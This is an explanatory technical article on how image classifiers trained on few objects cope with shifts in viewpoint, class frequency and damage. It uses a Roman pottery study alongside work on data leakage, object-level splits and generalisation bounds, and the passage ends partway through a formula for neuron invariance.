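# Robustness of deep image classifiers trained on small datasets to changes in viewpoint, class frequency and object damage

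## Small datasets and three ways test images can differ

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs by adjusting millions of numbers called weights. Their accuracy usually drops on photographs that differ from the training examples. Training on examples of only a few objects does little to prepare a network for such differences.

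Núñez Jareño, van Helden and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Scarce Information*, trained networks to sort Roman tableware from the Museum of London into nine types, using photographs of only four pots per type. Suppose someone gives such a network a photograph of a badly broken pot, taken from directly above. Archaeologists usually view a pot in profile, the outline from the side, but the profile is very hard to see from above, and the break has removed part of it. The pot may also belong to a type that is far more common in the museum than among the training pots. Test images can therefore differ from training images in viewpoint, object damage and class frequency.

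### What the network computes

The network produces one score per class for each image. A last step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest number. These numbers are the classifier's posterior, the probability it gives each class after processing the image. The prior is the share of each class in a set of images or objects, before anyone looks at a particular image.

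Training minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, averaged over the training photographs. For a single photograph, the value is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. After each small batch of photographs (eight in the pottery study), an optimiser shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy. The network can therefore learn to use any feature of the image that raises the probability of the correct class, whether or not it has anything to do with the type of pot.

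Accuracy is the share of images the classifier labels correctly. Recall is the same share within one class, and a confusion matrix is a table of how often each true class gets each predicted label. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are correct. The robustness gap is accuracy under familiar conditions minus accuracy under changed ones.

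A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a rim on the left produces the same response as a rim on the right. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate through attention, which combines information from all the patches using weights computed from their contents. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes the CNN's design as a hard constraint and the transformer's as a soft preference. A transformer's design doesn't force it to respond alike to an object and its shifted copy, but it can learn to do so in training and can end up more consistent than a CNN. Neither design has a comparable built-in rule for an object turned upside down. The pottery study used only CNNs, with designs from 2014 to 2018.

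People rarely train a deep image classifier from scratch on a few dozen objects. They first pre-train it on a large or synthetic dataset. The standard choice is ImageNet, whose common version has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They then fine-tune the network by continuing the training on the small real dataset. A variant called feature extraction takes less computation because it freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a new final classifier on its outputs.

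### Splitting the change in two

Write x for an image and y for its class. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it always factors as

P(x,y) = P(x|y) P(y).

P(y) is the prior, and P(x|y) describes what photographs of class y look like, with all their angles, lighting and wear. Any difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is used on is a distribution shift, and the formula separates two kinds. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, and in appearance shift, P(x|y) changes. Changes in viewpoint and damage are both appearance shifts, since a cup is still the same type of cup when it is photographed from above or broken.

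One could also factor the distribution as P(y|x) P(x). Which order is more natural depends on the direction of causation. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) separates problems where the features determine the label from problems where the label determines the features. Credit scoring is of the first kind, because a borrower's behaviour makes the borrower good or bad. Pottery is of the second kind, because the form the potter made largely determines the photograph. It therefore makes sense to hold "what this form looks like" fixed and let how often each form occurs vary.

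Label shift reduces accuracy even though the images within each class look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the correct posterior is proportional to P(x|y) P(y). Suppose a pot of type A is three times as likely to produce a given photograph as a pot of type B. If the two types are equally common, the probability of A is 75%. If B is nine times as common, that probability falls to 25%, and the correct answer becomes B. The pottery data contain a shift of this kind, since 51 of the 162 pots belong to one class and only 8 to each of the two rarest, while the training sets held four pots of each class. Because only the prior has changed, reweighting the posteriors can correct for the shift.

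The research literature mostly uses other terms for these differences. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists covariate shift (the images change), label shift (the class frequencies change) and concept shift (the relation between image and label changes). It counts blur, noise and bad weather as covariate shift. The strict definitions are narrower. In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), covariate shift changes the distribution of images but leaves P(y|x) the same. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), concept shift changes both P(x|y) and P(y|x). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still builds its theory on these two shifts, which it calls X shift and Y|X shift.

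Appearance shift can be either covariate shift or concept shift. If people start taking more photographs from above, equally for every class, the class probabilities for any given overhead photograph stay the same, so this is covariate shift. Damage can behave differently because, as Núñez Jareño and colleagues point out, some forms are sturdier than others. If a new batch contains many more breakages, mostly of fragile forms, then a broken pot is more likely to be of a fragile form than it was before. P(y|x) has changed, which is concept shift by the strict definition, even though the types are still defined the same way.

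### Why objects count for more than photographs

"Small" usually refers to the number of images. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022), in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, mean tens or hundreds of images per class, with no outside data for pre-training. The pottery collection is a respectable size by that count, with 5,373 photographs, about 33 per pot, but each network trained on just 36 pots. The number of pots matters more for a classifier that has to label new objects, so a small dataset is best understood as one with few distinct objects per class, however many photographs it has of each.

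The clearest evidence comes from experiments that vary the two numbers separately. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) filmed 30 household objects or toys in each of 12 categories for *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*. They retrained the last layer of Inception v3, a CNN pre-trained on ImageNet, and tested the network on ImageNet pictures of the same categories.

| Objects per class | Images per class | Error |
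|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 60.6% |
| 2 | 1,100 | 52.0% |
| 12 | 12 | 33.0% |
| 12 | 120 | 27.5% |
| 12 | 480 | 24.8% |
| 30 | 1,100 | 21.4% |

Training on twelve photographs of twelve different mugs gave much better results than training on 1,100 photographs of two mugs. The absolute figures are a little inflated because more than half of the categories had already appeared in the pre-training, but that applies to every row.

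A robotics study, *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), found the same with 15 classes and test objects that the classifiers had not trained on. With seven training objects per class, increasing the number of images per class from 350 to 10,500 improved accuracy little or not at all. Increasing the number of objects per class from one to seven, while keeping 900 images per class, raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and accuracy was still rising at seven objects.

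Four pots of one type will differ from the other 32 training pots in many ways unrelated to type, such as a stain, a chip in the rim or a redder surface. If one pot's chip is visible in thirty photographs, the network can use it to classify all thirty correctly, and the cross-entropy falls just as it would if the network had learned the profile. Extra photographs of that pot show the same chip, so training penalizes reliance on it only when another pot of the same type lacks it. Núñez Jareño and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem when they made synthetic training images by rotating scanned profile drawings around an axis. They smoothed the profiles first because a tiny flaw in one scan would have become a ring around every simulated pot of that class.

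Medical imaging has the same problem. Many studies of lung nodules shuffle CT images individually, which puts images of the same patient in both the training and the test data. According to *Are deep learning classification results obtained on CT scans fair and interpretable?*, networks trained this way can learn irrelevant features and show misleading accuracy, and they do poorly on new patients. Networks trained with patients kept separate between the two sets remain accurate on new patients. The equivalent for pots is an object-level split, which puts all photographs of an object in either the training or the test data.

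There is also some mathematics behind counting objects. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, survey results for examples that are not independent of each other. Draw a graph with a point for every photograph and a line between any two that depend on each other. Take the average of n quantities between 0 and 1, say the errors of a fixed classifier on n photographs. The probability that this average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most

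exp(−2nt²/χ).

Here χ, the fractional chromatic number, is roughly the number of groups needed so that no group contains two linked photographs. For independent photographs χ is 1. With k pots and m photographs of each, all photographs of the same pot are linked, so χ is m. Since n is km, the exponent becomes −2kt², which does not depend on the number of photographs per pot.

This is a worst case. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) notes that such a dependence on the chromatic number can be tight when the data fall into separate, fully linked groups. But it is tight only if further photographs of a pot add nothing new, and photographs from different sides usually add something. *Exploit Clues from Views* (2020) used computer models of objects and tested on classes absent from training. Additional views partly made up for a lack of objects, and the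 gains levelled off at around 40 objects per class and 8 views of each.

How the photographs are spread over the objects also matters. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) trained two CNNs and a small vision transformer from scratch on sets of equal size. In some sets, varied views of a few objects dominated and other objects appeared rarely; in others, all objects appeared equally often. The lopsided sets led to better recognition of new objects. The gain was small, and the lopsided sets still included rarer objects, so the result doesn't justify collecting fewer pots.

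### What the classical bound demands

How many examples would be enough? The classical answer uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, h, which is the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a problem with two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R_train + 2 √( 2 [h log(2eN/h) + log(2/δ)] / N ).

R is the expected error on new images, R_train the error on the training images and N the number of training images. Núñez Jareño and colleagues calculated that, for h = 4,096, a margin of 0.1 with probability 0.95 requires at least 35,238,500 examples. With all 5,373 of their photographs, the same formula gives a margin of about 3.5, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

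Even the 35 million is too low, because 4,096 is only the number of weights of a single neuron in the fully connected layers of VGG19, one of the study's four architectures. The study removed those layers before training. For a whole network, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that h grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. VGG-16, a slightly smaller network from the same family, has about 140 million weights in 16 layers. Multiplying weights by layers alone gives more than two billion, and the formula would require trillions of photographs.

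After pre-training on ImageNet and fine-tuning on four pots per class, the best of the four architectures correctly labelled 72% of photographs of unfamiliar pots, where guessing would give 11%. The networks therefore work without the trillions of pot photographs implied by the bound, which makes it a poor guide to how many to collect.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of ImageNet's more than one million training images with random ones and trained Inception v3 on them. The network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, even though they had no relation to the images. A family of networks that can memorise almost any labelling of a million images has a VC dimension so large that the VC bound gives no guarantee at that sample size. Yet the same architecture does well on new images when trained with real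 labels. Its VC dimension is the same whether the labels are real or random, so it cannot explain why the network generalises only with real ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of images and labels. Its absence therefore does not mean that learning will fail on the distribution at hand.

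Other bounds do better, and Wilson favours a kind that depends on the particular solution that training finds. Before seeing the data, one spreads a total weight of 1 over all possible solutions. The margin then depends on log(1/P), where P is the weight given to the solution that training found, and not on how many other solutions the network could have represented. Networks that compress to a small file can get meaningful guarantees this way, even with billions of parameters. Researchers dispute whether this explains why deep learning works. Wilson thinks old theory explains most of it. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that accounts based on the simplicity of individual solutions are incomplete, because what counts as simple depends on the chosen encoding, and they know of no theorem that ties such simplicity to good generalisation.

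Pre-training does little to reduce the VC count. If Inception v3 is frozen and only a final layer is trained on its 2,048 outputs, the formula still requires about 17.6 million images to tell one class from the rest. Yet Wang and colleagues classified two thirds of their test images correctly with twelve training images per class. The benefit of pre-training is fairly clearly the starting point it provides, which is chosen without reference to the small dataset and is close to a good solution. A bound of Wilson's kind can account for this by giving more weight to solutions near the starting point.

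A pretrained network still needs to be adapted to the new images. In the robotics study, networks trained only on ImageNet lost roughly 50 to 60% in accuracy on the robot's images of categories they already knew. Training a new final classifier on nine objects per category brought accuracy on a tenth, unfamiliar object to between 70 and 90%. When only a few objects per class were available, fine-tuning all the layers gave the worst results of the methods tried, so a network can also lose useful features by adapting too closely to those objects.

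All these bounds assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. A training set of 35 million photographs of intact, upright pots would meet the requirement calculated in the pottery paper, but the bound would not guarantee accuracy on a broken pot seen from above.

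## Measuring accuracy when there are few distinct objects

The lung-nodule studies that shuffled CT images individually suffered from data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the network during training. The same happens whenever someone randomly splits all the photographs of a small collection. The test score then partly measures how well the network recognizes objects it trained on.

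Leakage can produce a near-perfect score even when the labels are random. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) took brain scans of 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, replaced each person's diagnosis with a random label, and trained three CNNs on slices of the scans. When slices from one person could appear in both the training and test sets, the networks predicted the random label for 94 to 96% of test slices, because they had learned which label went with which brain. When all of a person's slices were kept in the same set, accuracy was between 49 and 53%, the same as guessing.

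With 33 photographs per pot, a random split makes such overlap practically certain. Suppose each photograph goes into the test set with probability q, independently of the others. For an object with k photographs, the chance that a given test photograph has at least one companion in the training set is

1 − q^(k−1),

a formula that Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, use to assess datasets before training anything. If q is 0.2, two photographs per object already give 80%. The least photographed pot in the Roman collection has 14, and there the chance falls short of 1 by less than one in a billion. Large web-collected datasets have much less overlap: *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) puts it at about 1.5 to 2% of ImageNet's test images by each of its two measures.

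### What an object-level split does to a score

Several studies have trained the same networks under both kinds of split. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, took 4,160 photographs of 172 discarded objects in 23 classes, from potato peel to syringes. Côté (2026), in *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images*, used 23,271 photographs of 998 tree trunks. Ghosh and colleagues used pictures of single cells cut out of larger microscope images, so test and training pictures can come from the same microscope image. Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, used pictures from fixed wildlife cameras, so test and training pictures can come from the same place and have the same trees and rocks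 in the background.

| Study and network | Shared unit | Units shared with training | New units only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagis and colleagues, ResNet-18, 200 people | person | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Yagis and colleagues, ResNet-18, 34 people | person | 99.0% | 57.5% |
| Schneider and colleagues, DenseNet201 | camera location | 95.6% | 68.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues, MobileNetV3-L from scratch | waste object | 98.2% | 79.5% |
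| Jahan and colleagues, MobileNetV3-L pre-trained | waste object | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, CRIC cells, six networks | microscope slide | 90.5% | 78.4% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, SIPaKMeD cells, twelve networks | microscope field | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Côté, ConvNeXt-V2 on whole photographs | tree | 99.2% | 91.9% |

The waste figures are macro-F1 scores and the rest are accuracies. Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that really belong to it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes.

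The inflation ranges from one point to more than forty, partly because a network that gets 98% on new objects has only two points left to gain. Pre-training also reduces it. The two MobileNetV3-L rows use the same architecture and photographs, but the inflation is about nine times as large without pre-training. With brain scans from 34 people instead of 200, accuracy on new people fell by 11 points, while the leaky score did not change.

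A gap of one or two points can be enough to spoil a comparison between networks. On the random split, three of Jahan and colleagues' pre-trained networks scored exactly 100.0%, which made them impossible to rank. MobileNetV3-L trained from scratch was 1.8 points behind its pre-trained version on that split and 18.4 points behind on new objects. Côté had a similar problem with bark. When no tree was in both the training and test sets, cutting the photographs into larger patches raised accuracy by 6.6 points, and a more elaborate way of combining the patches added a little more. On the random split, both ways of combining the largest patches reached 99.9%. On the SIPaKMeD cells, however, the order of the twelve networks stayed largely the same under both splits.

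A reasonable objection to these comparisons is that the lower score from an object-level split might come from less varied training data, since a random split puts nearly every object into the training set and an object-level split leaves some out. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on the SIPaKMeD cells. With the numbers of training pictures and microscope fields fixed, swapping in other cells from the test fields raised accuracy by 1.73 points. Using 43% more fields, with none from the test set, raised it by 0.00 points. Leakage therefore explains the gap on that dataset. However, they did not repeat the experiment on the CRIC cells, where the gap is twelve times as large, and their smaller training sets still drew on 504 fields. An extra object probably adds much more when there are only four pots per class, so the objection is stronger for a pottery collection.

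The usual tools fail to detect leakage in a finished network without retraining it. Ghosh and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each answer. About 22% of the influence fell outside the cell, both in networks with leakage and in those without it. Erasing most of the easily readable information about the microscope field from the networks' internal features didn't reduce the gap.

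The right unit for the split depends on what will be new when people use the classifier. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, points out that a text classifier can legitimately learn people's quirks if it will only ever process texts by people already in the data. By the same logic, a museum can split by photograph if it wants to match new photographs to pots in its own catalogue, but it has to split by pot if it wants to classify newly excavated ones. Splitting by object still doesn't test how well the classifier works in a new place. When Jahan and colleagues tried their pre-trained networks on waste photographed in another city, accuracy was 15 to 22 points lower than on new objects from their own collection.

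### How the pottery study divided its pots

Núñez Jareño and colleagues photographed the pots, a fine red ware called terra sigillata, with four models of smartphone. They set up three stations lined with light blue cloth and put the lamp in a different position at each. They planned to photograph each upright pot from directly above, from 45 degrees, from the side and from table level, then turn it and repeat, and finally stand it on its rim for four more pictures. They often departed from this plan, and the number of photographs per pot ranges from 14 to 100. They kept only types with at least eight pots, which left 5,373 photographs of 162 pots in nine classes.

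The team labelled each photograph by hand as standard (an upright pot seen from the side or at an angle), zenith (an upright pot seen from above) or flipped (a pot standing on its rim). A separate label, damaged, marks pots with at least half their circumference in poor condition. These labels make it possible to compute accuracy for one viewpoint or condition at a time.

For each of 20 partitions of the data, they drew four pots per class at random for training and two more per class for validation, then tested on the remaining 108 pots. On every partition, they trained each of four architectures from four sets of starting weights, for a total of 320 networks.

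Training stopped after ten passes through the data without a lower cross-entropy on the photographs of the validation pots, and the team kept the weights from the best pass. This works only if the validation objects are new to the network. Jahan and colleagues also held out whole objects for tuning, and one network's score on them dropped from about 93% to 89% when training went on too long. The drop suggests that the network was memorising the training objects, which validation photographs of those objects would probably not have revealed.

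A plain count of correct photographs would favour pots that someone happened to photograph 100 times. Núñez Jareño and colleagues therefore gave each test photograph the weight

P(g) / (number of test pots in class g × number of photographs of that pot),

where P(g) is the share of the score that they assign to class g. With equal shares, P(g) is 1/9 for every class. (They also computed a version with the museum's own class frequencies.) All photographs of a pot then count equally, and so do all pots within a class.

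Because each class counts equally toward overall accuracy, single pots in the small classes have a large effect on it. The largest class has 45 test pots in each partition, and the two smallest have two each. One pot accounts for 0.25% of the score in the largest class and 1/18, or 5.6%, in the two smallest, so a single unusual pot in a rare class can move overall accuracy by more than five points.

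### What one split would have missed

Inception v3 with ImageNet weights had an average accuracy of 0.72 over the 20 partitions, with a range of 0.61 to 0.82. The runs differed only in which pots were in which set and in the randomness of training.

If the study had used only one partition, it could have reported any result in that range and drawn the wrong conclusions from its comparisons. The worst result for Inception v3 is below the best for VGG19 (0.65), although VGG19 was 17 points worse on average. The best result for Inception v3 with ImageNet weights equals its average after the best synthetic pre-training, so an unlucky choice of partitions could have made the pre-training look useless. Núñez Jareño and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the same 20 partitions for all the networks, so each comparison involves the same test pots.

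Núñez Jareño and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.72 with a margin of 0.02. The margin describes how precisely 20 partitions estimate the average over all possible partitions of the same 162 pots. In each of the two rarest classes, eight pots fill 40 test places over the 20 partitions, so each pot is tested about five times. Using a thousand partitions would make the margin much smaller without adding any pots. The uncertainty about accuracy on pots from another collection is larger, and more partitions would not reduce it. The researchers put more trust in the improvement between training methods than in the absolute accuracies.

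Cross-validation is an alternative to repeated random draws. Jahan and colleagues divided their objects into five groups and tested on each group once, after training on the other four. Every object is tested exactly once, which makes the difficult ones easy to find. All 11 of their pre-trained networks misclassified the same potato peel. Three of the five hardest objects happened to be in the fifth group, where scores were 89 to 94%, compared with pooled scores of 96 to 99%. Testing on that group alone would have made the networks look considerably less accurate.

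### How many independent photographs the collection is worth

A network's classifications of photographs of the same pot tend to be right or wrong together. The intraclass correlation r measures this tendency as the share of the variation in correctness that lies between pots. If r is 0, knowing that the network got one photograph right does not help predict whether it will get another photograph of the same pot right. If r is 1, the network gets either all photographs of a pot right or all of them wrong.

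Take m photographs of one pot, and let the correctness of each have variance s². The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m−1) covariances of size r·s², divided by m²:

(s²/m) · [1 + (m−1)r].

For independent photographs it would be s²/m. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is therefore the amount by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of photographs n by it gives the effective sample size,

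n / (1 + (m−1)r).

The pottery collection has about 33.2 photographs per pot. The study does not report r, so this example uses 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 32.2 × 0.5, or about 17, so the 5,373 photographs provide as much information as about 315 independent ones. With r at 0.1, the effective number would be about 1,270. With r at 1, it would be 162, one for each pot, which is the worst case that the graph-based bound in the previous section has to cover. With r at 0.5, taking ten times as many photographs of the same pots would raise the effective number only from 315 to 323.

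This number depends on the quantity being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating a 95th percentile. For pots, r could well differ between overhead and side views, or between two networks. r has to be estimated from the results at hand, by comparing how much accuracy varies between pots with how much it varies within them.

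The 108 test pots of one partition have roughly 3,580 photographs. If these were independent, the 95% margin around an accuracy of 0.72 would be about 1.5 points either way. With r at 0.5, the margin grows to about 6 points. Giving every class an equal share of the score widens the margin further, because a few pots from rare classes then make up much of the score. If accuracy varies about as much between pots in every class, the weighted score is only as precise as an unweighted score from 43 pots, and the margin is close to 10 points. The spread between the 20 partitions is about the same size, although the comparison is rough because the partitions also differ in their training pots.

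Anglin simulated the effect of ignoring the clustering. In one set of simulations, 5 to 50 people each contributed about 30 texts, the classifier's true score was 0.90 and r was about 0.11. Standard 95% intervals contained the true score only about 65% of the time. Anglin also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of labelled texts among people. With 400 texts and r at 0.1, the margin was 4.3 points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50. The same holds for photographs, so for a test set it's better to photograph more pots than to take more pictures of each.

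### Four ways to split a set of gearbox parts

The pottery partitions test a network on new pots of familiar types. In *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025) used test objects that were progressively less like the training objects. They took apart two car gearboxes, photographed 46 parts tooth by tooth, and cut the pictures into 15,588 small patches. Each patch is labelled OK or not OK according to the visible wear. Light scratches count as OK, but larger pits, deformed edges and corroded surfaces do not.

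The gearbox network's labels describe damage, so it should detect wear on any kind of part, whereas a pottery classifier should recognize the form despite wear. The gearbox results therefore show how well a damage detector works on new parts, but they can't show how damage affects object recognition.

Bauer and colleagues used four splits:

- at random, with patches of every part on both sides;
- by camera setting, so that a part can be on both sides but the same side of its teeth cannot;
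- by part, with identical parts grouped together;
- by category, so that all parts of one kind, such as the synchroniser collars, are missing from training.

On the random split, every network trained in full had an average F1 above 96%. On new categories, the averages were between 63% and 71%. Networks with a frozen DINOv2 feature extractor, a vision transformer pre-trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, fell from 91.3% to 63.3%. CNNs and transformers did about equally well, and the larger transformers had no advantage.

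Most of the individual parts are either mostly OK or mostly not OK. A network can therefore do well on the random split by recognising the part and giving its usual label, without detecting wear. Bauer and colleagues suspect that this also explains why no network got above 97.2%, since the shortcut gives the wrong answer for the occasional worn patch on a good part. The shortcut doesn't work on a new category, but the parts also look different there, so the total fall of 25 points or more reflects both the removal of leakage and a real shift in appearance. The split by part is the one to compare with the pottery results.

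To discourage the shortcut, Bauer and colleagues added a contrastive loss to the cross-entropy. Just before its final layer, a network turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. For a batch of N patches with embeddings v and labels y, the extra term is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ(j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ) exp(−d(vᵢ,vⱼ)/T) / Σ(k≠i) exp(−d(vᵢ,vₖ)/T) ].

Here d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. T, set to 2, controls how quickly the influence of distant patches fades. The upper sum covers the other patches with the same label, and the lower sum covers all other patches. L is therefore small when a patch's closest neighbours share its label. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus 0.2 times L, which moves the embedding of a worn gear wheel towards that of a worn synchroniser ring and away from that of an intact gear wheel.

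With this loss, the average F1 of a ResNet-50 on new categories rose from about 71% to 76%. It rose by about one point on the splits by camera setting and by part, and barely at all on the random split. Most of the five-point gain came from one category, the synchroniser bodies. F1 fell by about one point on the collars and rings, and neither version of the network did well on splines. An improvement in one category out of four is a reason to try the method on other data, but weak evidence that it works in general. The average alone would have made the method look much more convincing.

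### A procedure for a small study

1. Record which object each photograph shows, and split by object. Put identical copies in the same group, and keep the validation objects separate from the training objects too. If the classifier will have to work in another museum or with another camera, hold out a museum or a camera as well. Publish the object labels and the split. Jahan and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of waste classification, and none had split by object.

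2. Repeat the split, either with random draws, as in the pottery study, or with cross-validation over objects. Use the same splits for every network, compare the networks split by split, and report the lowest and highest scores along with the average. If there are too few objects to fill a test set in every class, merge classes or leave some out before training.

3. Weight the photographs so that each object in a class counts equally, and state how much each class contributes to the total.

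4. Report each viewpoint, condition and class separately, with the number of distinct objects behind each figure. Núñez Jareño and colleagues did this for damage, and the counts are sobering: for one class, a partition had on average 0.2 damaged test pots. When a figure rests on two or three objects, it's more informative to list the result for each object than to give a percentage.

5. Compute intervals over objects. One method is the hierarchical bootstrap. Draw test objects at random with replacement within each class, then draw photographs with replacement within each chosen object, and recompute the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. If the network got every photograph of a class's two test pots right, every repetition will give 100% for that class, which is far too confident. Anglin's remedy is to add one artificial individual with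 one right and one wrong answer before resampling. Such intervals can be wide even when accuracy is high. For their best network, Jahan and colleagues resampled whole objects and got a macro-F1 of 98.8% with an interval from 94.5 to 99.4%, based on 4,160 photographs but only 172 objects.

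## Changes of viewpoint

A photograph records the horizontal and vertical position of each visible point of an object, but not its distance from the camera. Without that distance, software cannot compute what the object would look like from another side. This makes it harder to prepare a network for a change of viewpoint than for a change in brightness or a tilted camera.

### What turning an object does to its image

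Rotating a picture is easy. If the angle is a, the point at (x, y) moves to

(x cos a − y sin a, x sin a + y cos a).

Everything in that formula is in the picture, so a program can rotate any photograph without knowing what it shows. Now suppose the object itself turns by the angle a around a vertical axis. If the camera is far away, a point at horizontal position x moves to

x cos a + z sin a,

where z is how far the point lies in front of the axis. The photograph doesn't contain z. Take a mug whose handle points at the camera, with its front wall 4 cm from the axis and the tip of its handle 8 cm from it. Both are at x = 0. After a quarter turn the wall is at 4 cm and the handle sticks out to 8 cm, where it changes the whole outline. Half of the surface that faced the camera has disappeared around the side, and the surface that replaces it was not in the first photograph at all. Researchers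 call this rotation in depth, or out-of-plane rotation, as opposed to in-plane rotation of the picture.

An intact, plain pot made on a wheel has the same outline from every side, so moving the camera around it changes little, and the height of the camera matters most. If the camera looks down at an angle e from the horizontal, a rim of diameter D appears as an ellipse D wide and D sin e high, and a wall of height h appears h cos e high. Two bowls that are both 12 cm across, one 4 cm high and the other 6 cm, are easy to tell apart from the side. At 45 degrees their walls appear 2.8 and 4.2 cm high, and from directly above the walls disappear, leaving two identical circles (though perspective and shading still give faint hints of depth). No operation on the picture can recover the side view, because the same circle would have to turn into two different bowls.

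According to Núñez Jareño and colleagues, two of the nine pottery classes, Dr35 and Dr36, have nearly the same shape and decoration and differ mainly in size and the ratio of height to radius. They cropped every photograph around the pot and scaled it to a standard size, which removes most of the information about size. An overhead view also hides the ratio.

Flipping the picture comes closer to reproducing an upside-down pot, but only at eye level, where the flipped picture and a photograph of the overturned pot have the same outline. From 45 degrees above, a flipped photograph of an upright bowl still shows the inside of the bowl, while a photograph of a bowl standing on its rim shows the foot and outer wall. Getting that view by flipping would require a photograph of the upright bowl from below, where the table blocks the camera's view.

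### Pots from the side, from above and upside down

On the pottery photographs, Inception v3 was generally most accurate on side views (labelled "standard") and less accurate on overhead and upside-down views. Núñez Jareño and colleagues plot the accuracy for each class but do not list the values, so the ranking of the views is clearer than the size of the differences.

They suggest a different main cause for each of the two weaker views. Overhead photographs may contain too little information because the profile is hidden, and there were also fewer of them than side views. For upside-down pots, whose profile is clearly visible, they suspect a shortage of examples. Side views outnumber upside-down ones six to one among all the photographs the team took at the museum, including those of pots they later left out. Features that work only for side views therefore lower the cross-entropy on most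 of the training photographs. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither.

Pre-training on the best set of synthetic pots, which were shown at a variety of angles, raised the average accuracy of Inception v3 by about ten points. The gain was about the same for all three views. If the network did badly on upside-down photographs only because it had trained on too few unusual views, the extra views should have helped most with those photographs. This is only weak evidence of another cause, because the synthetic images may not have included many upside-down pots, and fine-tuning on the real photographs brought the original imbalance back.

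The plan called for four upside-down photographs of each pot, including one from directly above. That view shows the underside of the foot, and the profile is as hard to make out as in any other overhead view, so missing information could explain part of that gap too. A third possible cause is the pre-training on ImageNet, since people rarely photograph cups upside down.

A fairly simple experiment could separate these causes. It would use the same pots and the same 20 partitions to train two sets of networks, each on the same total number of photographs. The first set would train on equal numbers of side, overhead and upside-down photographs, and the second on photographs with the six-to-one ratio reversed. If a shortage of examples is to blame, the upside-down gap should close in the first set, and side views should become the weaker ones in the second. If overhead photographs lack information,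 accuracy on them should stay lower even in a network trained only on overhead photographs. Repeating the experiment with networks trained only on rendered pots would remove the influence of ImageNet. Showing the overhead photographs to a few archaeologists would also help. If specialists can't tell the forms apart from above either, a better network is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Controlling which views the network trains on

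*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a network trained on one car model from the front and another from the side can recognise the first model from the side. Each dataset is arranged as a grid, with categories as rows and viewpoints as columns. One uses six categories and six viewing directions from iLab-2M, a collection of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. Another, Biased-Cars, contains 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models, each seen from five ranges of direction.

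They set aside one cell in every row and every column for testing, which left 30 cells for training in iLab-2M and 20 in Biased-Cars. They then trained CNNs from scratch on a growing number of the training cells. The total number of images stayed the same, so adding a combination left fewer images of the others.

Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as the training combinations became more varied, while accuracy on familiar combinations fell slightly. The researchers checked that the gain did not come merely from training angles lying closer to the test angles. Their score is the geometric mean of the networks' accuracy in naming the category and in naming the direction, and category accuracy alone did not rise with every increase in variety. Still, the result is encouraging for pots, because it suggests that upside-down photographs of one type can help a network classify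 upside-down photographs of another.

Madan and colleagues also examined single neurons, the units inside a network that each output one number. They scaled this activity to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged it for every cell of the grid. For the category to which a neuron responds most, let A be its average activity, and let B be its average for all other categories. Its selectivity is

S = (A − B) / (A + B),

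and its invariance is

I = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity),

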